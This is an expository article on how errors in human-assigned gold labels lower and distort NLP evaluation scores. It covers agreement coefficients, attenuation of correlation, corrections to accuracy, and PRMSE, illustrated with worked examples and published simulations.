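# How unreliable gold labels distort measured model quality in language processing, and which measures reveal it

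## What gold labels are and how their reliability is measured

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computing that deals with human language, including translation, search and essay grading. Researchers usually evaluate an NLP model by running it on a test set, a collection of texts kept out of the model's training, and comparing its output for each text with a stored answer called the gold label. They count the gold label as correct whatever its source, so when the label is wrong, a model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for making the same mistake.

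Gold labels often begin as human judgements. A rater, often called an annotator, reads an item and assigns a category (a comment is toxic or not) or a score (a translation gets 3 out of 4 for fluency). Raters misread, tire and disagree, so trust in a model's score depends on trust in the labels. Many of the tools for measuring label reliability come from psychology, where test designers faced the same problem.

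### How a test set gets its labels

The cheapest way to label data is to have one person rate each item. Barrett and Sherman (2019) describe a project that did this in *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics*. Legal professionals scored 35,136 pairs of sentences from 1 to 4 by how closely one paraphrased the other. Twice a week, several raters also scored the same batch of 60 to 150 pairs so that the organisers could check whether they still agreed.

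When several raters label every item, researchers usually combine their answers by majority vote for categories and by averaging for scores. Whether a majority vote makes a fair target for a model is disputed. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, had three trained raters score each answer and used the mean as the reference score. In adjudication, people first judge each item independently, and then someone, typically an expert, settles the label wherever they disagree. For *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), a corpus for tracking how slang changes meaning, two people labelled all the sentences separately, and the team's adjudicator, who had a degree in linguistics, decided the items on which they differed. This procedure does not correct items on which both people made the same mistake.

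Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of the publications with labels to combine, 34% used a majority vote and 14% had someone curate the labels by hand. In 46%, the method was unclear or missing.

Once the gold labels are fixed, researchers score a model by comparing its output with them. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's label equals the gold label. F1, which suits tasks where one class is rare, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of items the model assigned to the class that also have that gold label. Recall is the share of items with that gold label that the model assigned to the class. For scores on a scale, researchers compute the correlation between the model's scores and the gold scores, which reaches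 1 when the two rise together in a straight line.

### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, a statistical account of measurement from psychology, splits every label H into two parts:

H = T + E

T is the true score, the average score the item would get from an unlimited number of raters of the same kind. E is the error, the amount by which this rater on this occasion departed from that average. Errors average out to zero and have no correlation with T, so the variances add:

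Var(H) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, Var(T) / Var(H), and runs from 0 to 1. If the true scores of a batch of essays have variance 0.9 and rater error has variance 0.6, reliability is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. On a more uniform batch, where the true scores have a variance of only 0.3, the same raters with the same error variance would have a reliability of 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33.

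Nobody observes T, but a second rater makes the ratio possible to estimate. Let two interchangeable raters score the same items, so that H₁ = T + E₁ and H₂ = T + E₂, with errors of equal variance that are unrelated to the true score and to each other. The covariance of their labels is

Cov(H₁, H₂) = Var(T) + Cov(T, E₂) + Cov(E₁, T) + Cov(E₁, E₂) = Var(T)

because the last three terms are zero. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, whose product here is Var(H). The correlation between the two raters is therefore Var(T) / Var(H), the reliability of one rater's labels.

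An average of several raters' scores is more reliable than a single rater's score because the error variance is divided by the number of raters, while the true-score variance stays the same. Three raters from the essay example would give an average with reliability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes the intraclass correlation, which estimates the true-score share of the variance directly and has separate versions for a single rater and for an average. It is well established in psychology and medicine but less common in NLP.

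The most questionable assumption is that the two errors are independent. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native speakers label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Kappa, a coefficient of agreement explained below, was 0.98 for tweets that raters labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. Raters working at the same moment may have shared cues unrelated to the text. If so, their errors were positively correlated (Cov(E₁, E₂) > 0), and their agreement overstated the reliability of the labels.

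### Coefficients of agreement

For categories, researchers mostly use measures of inter-rater agreement. Percentage agreement, P_o, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that two raters who both favour one category will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall label proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

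Take two raters who each read the same 100 comments and look for toxic ones:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: not toxic | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Two raters each label 6 of 100 comments as toxic, and they agree on 92 of the 100. The agreement expected by chance is P_e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If the two categories were equally common, the same eight disagreements would give a kappa of 0.84. Kappa is low here because the raters rarely agree on which comments are toxic. Of the ten comments that at least one rater called toxic, only two were called toxic by both.

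For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) had a team check how 200 machine-learning papers reported the labeling of their data. When team members recorded whether a paper gave a reliability figure, their first answers matched the final answer 85.8% of the time on average, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.121. Geiger and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the skewed distribution of answers and advise against relying on alpha for such data. That advice is reasonable for their own survey, because the team discussed every disagreement. But for a test set meant to show whether a model can find a rare class, the low alpha is a more useful warning than the high percentage of matching answers.

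Ordered scores need a measure that treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one. Quadratic weighted kappa charges each disagreement by the square of its distance:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here O_ij is the share of items that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and K is the number of points on the scale. On a four-point scale, a disagreement between neighbouring scores counts one ninth as much as a disagreement between the lowest and highest scores.

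Krippendorff's alpha is also based on disagreement. Its formula, α = 1 − D_o / D_e, compares how much the raters actually disagreed (D_o) with how much they would disagree if each drew labels at random from the pool of everyone's labels (D_e). It can be used with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it works for categories or scales, depending on the distance function chosen. For the toxic comments, alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, considered values of 0.8 and above acceptable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 sufficient only for tentative conclusions. In the publications that Klie and colleagues examined, alpha was mostly below 0.67 and rarely exceeded 0.8.

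### What lies behind a disagreement

An agreement coefficient counts disagreements regardless of cause, and there are at least three causes. A rater may make a mistake, such as missing a "not". A rater may be torn between two answers and choose differently on different days, which is random variation in judgement. Or two careful raters may hold different, defensible views of an item that has no single answer. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement where more than one view is plausible, and argued that researchers should stop discarding it.

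The equation H = T + E counts all three as part of E. When raters split evenly on an item, T lies halfway between the two groups, at a value that no rater gave. Such items can be common. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 safety ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations, and the "safe" and "unsafe" votes were nearly even on around a quarter of them. Three raters drawn at random from an evenly split group will be unanimous about one time in four, and the resulting gold label would not show the split.

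MNLI is a widely used set of sentence pairs in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from the other. When new raters labelled pairs from it for *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), their labels varied even on items where the original raters had all agreed. The new raters could choose several labels at once, but 83% of responses contained just one, so much of the variation was between people who each had a definite opinion.

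Asking the same rater twice helps separate the causes of disagreement, since a rater with a settled view should give the same label again and an undecided one often will not. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time, while different workers agreed with each other 67% of the time. Earlier raters had disagreed on these items, so consistency on ordinary items is probably higher. In the chatbot study by Aroyo and colleagues, 19 people took part in both rounds, which were four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

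Repeat ratings do not settle whether an individual item is straightforward, ambiguous or subjective. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two postdoctoral researchers to sort the items into these three categories. Kappa between the two researchers ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their classifications had no significant relation to how consistently the crowdworkers had answered.

Consistency can also change between rounds of scoring. Two raters rescored some of the texts for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025). Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either rater's own first and second scores. Either the first round contained far more error, or the two raters had come to share a new understanding of the scale. In both cases, a reliability figure describes the procedure as carried out in one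 round and may not hold for the next.

### How often researchers report reliability

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers at the main NLP venues. It found no agreement measure for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) in 2018–2021 and for 1,103 of 1,901 (58%) in 2022–2025. These counts include tasks with a single rater, where agreement cannot be measured. Authors described quality control less often when the ratings were used to evaluate a model than when they were used to build a dataset.

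Dataset papers do somewhat better. Klie and colleagues found that, of those with human raters, 52% gave an agreement figure and 18% estimated the share of wrong labels. None gave a confidence interval for the agreement figure. Estimates of the share of wrong labels often rest on small samples. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from the dataset, which covers relations between people and organisations, and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later checked every item and found a rate of 23.9%.

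Across other disciplines, Geiger and colleagues found 45 papers that had collected new human labels. Six of them mentioned more than one rater per item, and three gave a reliability figure. Papers report within-rater consistency even less often. Abercrombie and colleagues found it in 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language processing research.

### Why high agreement does not prove the labels right

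Random error has mean zero and is unrelated to the item, its true score and the model's output, so it averages out as raters are added. Systematic error shifts labels in a particular direction, as when one rater marks everything half a point low or a whole group mistakes irony for hostility. Correlation cannot detect the rater's low marking, because a constant offset leaves it unchanged. Adding more raters from the same group does not correct the misreading of irony, and a model trained on their labels can learn the same error. Because the true score is defined as an average over such raters, a misreading they all share counts as part of the true score and can even raise reliability.

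Measurement theorists distinguish reliability, whether a measurement repeats, from validity, whether it captures the intended thing. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on label quality and objects to treating agreement as evidence of validity, since raters may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Raters may also agree on a label while understanding the text differently, which happened in about 13% of cases in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), where raters explained their choices. One rater's self-consistency is weaker evidence than agreement between raters. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the only rater of a grammatical corpus of medieval Latin repeated earlier decisions more than 99% of the time on recurring phrases, but this does not show that a second Latinist would have made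 the same decisions.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, worked out what a given kappa implies for a test set. They assume that raters always agree on easy items and choose labels at random on hard ones, in which case kappa roughly estimates the share of easy items. If two raters label 1,000 items in two equally common categories and agree on 900, kappa is 0.8, which most researchers would accept. But the 100 disagreements imply that the raters agreed by chance on about 100 other hard items. At 95% confidence there could be 125 of these, nearly 14% of the agreed set. Two models that do equally well on the easy items could then differ by up to 35 correct answers through chance alone.

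Suppose five raters label 1,000 items and agree unanimously on 660. Kappa is about 0.64, low enough for many researchers to discard the data. But five raters guessing at random on a hard item rarely all choose the same label, so at 95% confidence no more than 5% of the unanimous items are hard. The set with the lower kappa yields the cleaner benchmark, although it leaves out hard items. The calculation depends on raters never being wrong about easy items. An easy item that all five misread in the same way would enter the benchmark as clean.

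## How random label error lowers accuracy and correlation, and how to correct for it

Random error in gold labels makes any model that does better than chance look worse than it is. Short formulas give the size of this effect, and anyone who knows how often the labels are wrong can invert the formulas to estimate the model's score against correct labels.

### The effect on accuracy

Take a task with two classes. Let a be the model's true accuracy, measured against the answers careful experts would settle on, and let e be the share of gold labels that are wrong. Assume that the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors. The model's output matches the gold label when both are right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the items. It also matches when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. That happens on a share (1 − a)e. So

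observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If one label in ten is wrong at random in a two-class task, a perfect model scores 90%, a model that guesses still scores 50%, and accuracies in between move towards 50%. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%, so a gap of five points shrinks to four. In general, a label error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e. The distortion looks larger when counting mistakes. The better model makes half as many as the other, yet the test shows 14 mismatches per hundred items against 18.

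A smaller gap takes more items to detect. When two models answer the same two-class test set, exactly one of them is scored correct on each item where they differ, whether or not the gold label is right. Label errors therefore change which model is scored correct on these items, but not how many such items there are. The measured gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, while its standard error stays almost the same. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

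| Share of wrong labels (e) | Score of a perfect model | Gap between two models, as a multiple of the true gap | Items needed, as a multiple of the number with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.40 | 6.3 |

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 90% and 88% and give different answers on a tenth of the items. With clean labels, about 960 items are enough for the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 10% of labels wrong, it takes about 1,500 items, and with 20% wrong, about 2,660. The number of items required grows faster when each model is tested on its own sample, because label error also moves scores toward 50%, where they vary more from sample to sample. For models at 95% and 90% tested on separate samples, a 10% error rate roughly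 triples the number required.

How much this matters depends on the error rate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. At that rate, a two-class comparison needs about 15% more items, which is tolerable. The lower ceiling is a bigger problem. A perfect model would score 96.7%, so a model that scored 96% would seem to have more room for improvement than it does.

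The same arithmetic can help decide how to divide a labelling budget. If single raters are wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three independent raters is wrong 10.4% of the time. A budget of 3,000 labels can cover 3,000 items with one label each, equivalent to about 1,080 clean items for comparing two models, or 1,000 items with a majority label, equivalent to about 630. Labelling more items once each is better here, provided the errors are random. Some items still need a second rater to estimate e.

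### More than two classes, and rare ones

With K classes, a wrong model and a wrong label no longer have to coincide. If a wrong gold label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 incorrect classes, it matches a given wrong answer with probability e/(K − 1), and

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e/(K − 1)

When a fraction e of the gold labels is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e. If the errors are spread evenly over K classes, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − eK/(K − 1), which is 1 − 2e for two classes and approaches 1 − e for many. With 10% of labels wrong, a five-point gap becomes 4.0 points with two classes and 4.4 with five. Real label errors tend to fall on a few similar classes. If the models confuse the same classes, the gap shrinks more than it would with evenly spread errors, closer to the two-class case.

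Random label errors lower F1 more when the class of interest is rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 comments are toxic and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. Three toxic comments lose their toxic label and 47 harmless ones gain it, so 104 comments are labeled toxic, of which only 57 are. A perfect model flags the 60 toxic comments. Its measured accuracy and precision are both 0.95, but its recall is 57/104, or 0.55, which wrongly suggests that it misses almost half of the toxic comments. Its F1 is 0.70.

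### Correcting an accuracy score

Solving the two-class formula for a gives the correction:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

When 10% of labels are wrong, an observed accuracy of 86% corrects to 0.76 / 0.80 = 95%. Lam and Stork (2003) studied this situation in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assuming that the rater's error rate is known and that the rater and the classifier are statistically independent. They calculated how many items with noisy labels provide as much information about a classifier's accuracy as one item with a perfect label, and considered the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

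That conclusion holds less well for very accurate models. When 10% of labels are wrong, the formula above gives one clean item the value of about 2.6 noisy ones for a model whose true accuracy is 90%, about 4 for a model at 95%, and about 15 for a model at 99%. A near-perfect model's score on clean labels hardly varies from sample to sample, so almost all the uncertainty in its noisy score comes from label errors.

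The corrected accuracy is also sensitive to e. An observed 86% implies a true accuracy of 90% if 5% of labels are wrong, 95% if 10% are, and 100% if 14% are. Any higher value of e gives an accuracy above 100%, a sign that the estimate of e is too high or that the label errors are not independent of the model's errors.

Agreement between raters gives one estimate of the label error rate. If two raters each err independently at rate e on a two-class task, they agree on a share P_o = (1 − e)² + e² of the items, so 1 − 2e = √(2P_o − 1). Raters who agree on 82% of items therefore have an error rate of about 10%. *Leveraging Inter Rater Agreement for Classification in the Presence of Noisy Labels* gives a more general method for estimating the distribution of label noise from agreement statistics. Any such estimate is too low when raters make the same mistakes.

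When the model's errors and the label errors are related in an unknown way, the model's true error rate can only be bounded, and Lam and Stork derived upper and lower bounds for it. A simple version adds the label error rate to the measured error rate and subtracts it. If the model disagrees with the labels on 14% of items and 10% of the labels are wrong, the model's true error rate is between 4% and 24%.

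### Why the same errors do less harm in training

The common claim that machine learning is robust to noisy labels rests mostly on evidence from training data. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for texts with given features, and errors with mean zero cancel out in that average as the number of examples grows. They don't cancel in a test set, because the evaluator compares each output with one label. Enlarging the test set only makes the estimate of the lowered score more precise.

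In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta used artificial data to separate the two effects. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five correct labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate a careless rater. They repeated this at 200 levels of reliability, from a kappa of 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of relationship between feature and label. Each time, they trained a neural network on 2,000 items with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

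When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. Random errors contain no pattern to learn, so the network learned the real relationship even at very low kappa, but some of its correct answers counted as mistakes against the corrupted labels. The gap between the two scores grew with the strength of the relationship. Evaluators normally have only the corrupted labels, so they would have seen only the lower score. Errors with a pattern had the more dangerous effect of inflating the score.

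Random label errors can lower measured accuracy much more in the test set than in the training set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested the effect of training errors on a classifier that sorts texts into twelve topics, using 2,818 training examples. Replacing 20% of the training labels at random lowered its accuracy on held-out items by 3.4 points. By the K-class formula, the same corruption of the test labels would lower the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time by about 18 points. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies lost 6.9 points from the same training errors. When the training errors instead swapped topics that are easy to confuse, the losses rose to 7.4 points for the first classifier and 10.1 for the simpler one.

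Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (2009), report that spam labels from user feedback or third-party adjudication contain more errors than the best filters make, even when those filters are trained on labels from the same source. They consider such labels appropriate for training but problematic for scoring filters. When a filter is more accurate than the gold labels, most of the errors counted against it are cases where the filter is right and the label is wrong.

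### The effect on correlation

For scores on a scale, the corresponding formula follows from the equation H = T + E, in which a rater's score H is the true score T plus an error E. Let M be the model's score. If the error is unrelated to the model's output,

Cov(M, H) = Cov(M, T) + Cov(M, E) = Cov(M, T)

Random error leaves the covariance alone. But it widens the spread of the labels, by which the correlation divides. Hence

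Cor(M, H) = Cov(M, T) / (SD(M) × SD(H)) = Cor(M, T) × SD(T) / SD(H) = Cor(M, T) × √reliability

This lowering of the correlation is called attenuation. The last step uses the definition of reliability as Var(T) / Var(H). A model that predicts true scores perfectly has a correlation of 1 with T, so its correlation with the labels is √reliability, which is 0.71 when reliability is 0.5.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that almost the same ceiling holds for quadratic weighted kappa if the model's scores have the same mean and variance as the labels. To test the approximation, Uto simulated 1,000 essays on a scale from 0 to 10, each with two raters, and compared the essays' true scores with the rounded average of the raters' scores. At the highest noise level, kappa was 0.797 and the predicted ceiling was 0.806. At the lowest, kappa was 0.990 and the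 predicted ceiling was 0.996.

Uto then estimated the ceilings of two real essay benchmarks. The ceiling averaged 0.926 across the eight prompts of ASAP, a set of English essays, and 0.816 across six aspects of writing for ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. A scoring model built on the language model BERT had average correlations of 0.759 with the ASAP labels and 0.571 with the ELLIPSE labels. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives roughly 0.82 and 0.70, so about a third of the apparent difference comes from the noisier ELLIPSE labels, and the rest is a real difference in how well the model predicts the scores.

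That division is the standard correction, and its result is the disattenuated correlation. In general, a researcher divides the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

Cor(T_X, T_Y) = Cor(X, Y) / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

When one of the measures is a model's output, researchers usually correct only for the labels and set the model's reliability to 1. Users receive the model's scores with any random variation included, so that variation is part of the performance being measured. With single ratings as labels, the formula becomes Cor(M, T) = Cor(M, H) / √Cor(H₁, H₂), because the correlation between two interchangeable raters equals the reliability of a single rating. If the label is the average of two ratings and the raters correlate at r, its reliability is 2r / (1 + r). The correction is largest where raters agree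 poorly, as they do on the quality of classroom teaching.

### A simulation with known true scores

Researchers can't check a corrected score on real data because they can't observe the true scores. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) therefore simulated an entire scoring programme in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*. They worked at ETS (Educational Testing Service), an American testing organisation that uses software to score essays and speech.

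They drew true scores for 10,000 simulated responses from a normal distribution. Its mean (3.84) and standard deviation (0.74) came from a real large-scale test scored from 1 to 6. They then simulated 200 raters by adding random error to the true scores and rounding to whole numbers. The raters were in four groups of 50, with average correlations between raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80, values the team had seen in practice.

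They also created 25 scoring systems in the same way, by adding errors of different sizes to the true scores, and sorted them into five groups of five, from "poor" to "perfect". The main measure of quality was R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the reference scores), which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a system that does no better than giving everyone the average score. The table shows how each group did against the true scores and against raters from the 0.65 group. The last column, added here as a check, multiplies the correlation with true scores by √0.65.

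| Systems | R² with true scores | Correlation with true scores | Correlation with raters | Correlation predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Perfect | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The attenuation formula predicts the simulated correlations to within 0.01, even though the raters' scores were rounded to whole numbers, which the formula does not account for.

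Next, Loukina and colleagues took one system from the "high" group, left its scores unchanged, and evaluated it against 50 pairs of raters from each group. Its mean correlation with the average of two raters was 0.69 for the raters who agreed least and 0.86 for those who agreed most. Many testing programmes accept an automated scorer at a correlation or quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, so the same system would narrowly fail with the first set of raters and pass comfortably with the second. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces the 0.70 convention to a framework published in 2012.

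Disattenuation removes the difference. When two raters correlate at 0.40, their average score has a reliability of 0.57, and 0.69 / √0.57 = 0.91. When they correlate at 0.80, the reliability is 0.89, and 0.86 / √0.89 = 0.91. Both results equal the correlation with true scores that the table gives for systems in this group.

Adding raters also works, but it can take many of them. As Loukina and colleagues averaged more ratings per response, up to 50, the measured performance approached its true value in every group of raters. They concluded that stable estimates would take at least ten additional ratings per response, and more where agreement is low. The reliability formula shows why so many are needed. The average of twelve raters who correlate at 0.40 is only as reliable as the average of two who correlate at 0.80.

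### Why subtracting human agreement does not help

Researchers in automated scoring have long known that scores depend on the raters. They usually try to correct for this by comparing the system's agreement with human scores to the agreement between human raters on the same data. One such measure, "degradation", is the correlation between two human raters minus the correlation between the system and the human score. A negative value means the system agrees with the human score better than the raters agree with each other. For the unchanged system, degradation ranged from −0.05 to −0.30 depending on the raters, so the subtraction did not remove the raters' influence.

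The reason is that the two correlations respond differently to noise. Let r be the correlation between two raters and c the system's correlation with true scores. If the reference is the average of both raters,

degradation = r − c × √(2r / (1 + r))

As raters become noisier, r falls faster than the square-root term, so the difference grows more negative and an unchanged system looks better relative to humans. A system with perfect scores (c = 1), judged against raters who correlate at 0.80, has a degradation of 0.80 − 0.94 = −0.14. A medium system (c = 0.86), judged against raters who correlate at 0.40, has a degradation of 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25, so it ranks above the perfect system on this measure.

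Loukina and colleagues produced this kind of reversal in a second test, which imitated a research literature where every paper uses its own dataset. They assigned each of the 25 systems its own pair of raters, whose quality was unrelated to the system's. Three of the five "medium" systems and two of the five "perfect" ones got raters from the noisiest group, while three of the five "low" systems got raters from the best group. Correlation, quadratic weighted kappa and R² still ranked the poor systems last but could not reliably separate the other groups. Degradation misplaced the poor systems too, and ranked some perfect systems below some medium ones. When all 25 systems were evaluated against the same pair of raters, the rankings were correct.

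### PRMSE, step by step

Disattenuation corrects a correlation, and a correlation takes no account of whether the model's scores are on the right scale. The "poor" systems in the simulation correlated at 0.71 with the true scores, yet their errors were as large as those from giving every response the average score. PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, corrects for rater error and also counts errors of scale. Shelby Haberman and colleagues developed it for educational testing. Its definition is

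PRMSE = 1 − E(M − T)² / Var(T)

This is R² with the unobservable true score in place of the rater's label. Neither E(M − T)² nor Var(T) can be measured directly, but both can be estimated if some responses have two independent ratings. Suppose the labels are single ratings with a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, and the mean squared difference between the model's scores and the labels is 0.6.

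1. Estimate the variance of rater error. Two ratings of the same response differ only through their errors, so their mean squared difference is twice the error variance. Here it is 1.0, and half of that gives Var(E) = 0.5.
2. Subtract the error variance from the variance of the labels to get the variance of the true scores: Var(T) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
3. Subtract the error variance from the model's squared error. Because rater error is unrelated to both T and M, E(M − H)² = E(M − T)² + Var(E). The model's squared error against true scores is therefore 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
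4. Compare the two results: PRMSE = 1 − 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Against the labels themselves, R² = 1 − 0.6 / 1 = 0.4. This understates the model's performance, because half of the variance in the labels is rater error that no model could predict, and the model captures 80% of the rest. Since R² = PRMSE × reliability, even a perfect model would have an R² of 0.5 on these labels.

Only some responses need a second rating. An evaluator can estimate the error variance from those responses, compute the model's squared error on the whole test set, and subtract the variance from the squared error. If each label is the average of two ratings, the variance to subtract is half as large.

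In the simulation, R² for the unchanged system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 as the raters varied, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, around the true value of 0.80. When each system had its own raters, ranking by PRMSE restored the correct order.

Casabianca and colleagues show how PRMSE relates to the disattenuated correlation:

PRMSE = Cor(M, T)² − (mean of M − mean of T)² / Var(T) − [SD(T) × Cor(M, T) − SD(M)]² / Var(T)

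The squared disattenuated correlation is thus the highest PRMSE a model can reach. PRMSE falls below it by the second term if the model's scores are too high or too low on average, and by the third if their spread is wrong. The "high" systems had a squared correlation of 0.83 but an R² with true scores of 0.80, because random variation made their scores spread slightly too widely. For the "poor" systems, the same defect reduced R² to about zero, despite a squared correlation of 0.5. The disattenuated correlation is the more relevant measure if a model's scores will be rescaled before use. PRMSE is more informative if the scores go straight to students or into a total with human marks.

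### When the corrections work

All of these corrections assume random error, and they can fail when errors depend on the item's difficulty. Suppose raters label 80% of items correctly and guess on the remaining 20%, so that 10% of labels are wrong. A model that labels the easy items correctly and guesses on the hard ones has a true and an observed accuracy of 90%, but the correction would raise its score to 100%. Loukina and colleagues leave open how PRMSE behaves when noise concentrates on hard cases, and Uto warns that raters with a shared bias would make the estimated ceilings too high. The corrections fail altogether when the model makes the same errors as the labels.

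Some of these assumptions depend on how an organisation arranges the rating. Loukina and colleagues advise having many raters each score different responses, so that one person's severity does not affect the whole set. The double-scored responses should be a random sample. The two sets of ratings should have similar means and variances and agree about equally well with the system's scores.

The corrections also need enough double-scored responses. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if raters correlate above 0.65. The absolute number matters, not the share of the test set. In their simulation, with raters who correlated at 0.40, PRMSE estimates for one system had a range of 1.01 when 100 responses had a second rating, 0.24 with 1,000 and 0.06 with all 10,000. With raters who correlated at 0.80, the ranges were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02.

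In small samples, the estimated PRMSE can exceed 1, although the true value by definition cannot. In the worked example, an estimated error variance of 0.62 instead of 0.5 would make the model's squared error against true scores 0.6 − 0.62 = −0.02 and its PRMSE 1.05. With 100 double-scored responses and the noisiest raters, some estimates in the simulation reached about 1.6. An estimate above 1 is clearly wrong, but a sample that underestimates the error variance by the same amount produces a PRMSE that is too low but still plausible.

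On a shared test set, the corrections never change how the systems rank. PRMSE subtracts the same error variance from every system's squared error and divides by the same true-score variance. Corrected accuracies and disattenuated correlations also preserve the ranking. The corrections don't recover lost precision either. Dividing a gap of four points by 0.8 restores it to five, but it widens the margin of error in the same proportion. Separating close systems on a leaderboard with noisy labels still requires more items or better labels.

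Correction helps most with comparisons across datasets, although some differences remain. Like reliability, PRMSE depends on how much the true scores vary. A model with a squared error of 0.1 against true scores has a PRMSE of 0.89 on a batch of essays whose true scores have a variance of 0.9, but 0.67 on a more uniform batch with a variance of 0.3. Loukina and colleagues therefore leave it to the evaluator to judge whether two datasets are similar enough to compare.

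### How high PRMSE should be

Testing programmes that require a minimum agreement with human labels before adopting an automated scorer cannot automatically use the same threshold for PRMSE. A PRMSE of 0.70 corresponds to an observed correlation of 0.70 only if the labels have a reliability of 0.70 and the model's scores are on the best scale. The more reliable the labels, the higher the observed correlation needed to reach that PRMSE.

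Casabianca and colleagues, also at ETS, looked for a PRMSE threshold by measuring how PRMSE affected students' final results. They used an English proficiency test taken by 11,532 school students, 568 of whom had two human ratings. On a writing task that asked students to describe a picture, the automated scores had a PRMSE of 0.986. They made these scores less accurate in various ways, recalculated each student's written-language result and compared it with the result from human ratings. They did this for the full 32-question test and for shorter versions, in which the picture task counted for more of the result.

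Adding random noise to the automated scores did the most harm. With the original automated scores on a 16-question test, results differed from the human-scored ones by 7.9 points (root mean square). When noise lowered PRMSE to 0.46, the difference was 16.7 points, more than a fifth of the standard deviation of students' results. The share of students placed in the same proficiency level as under human scoring fell from 98.8% to 90.0%, compared with a drop from 99.3% to 96.8% on the full test.

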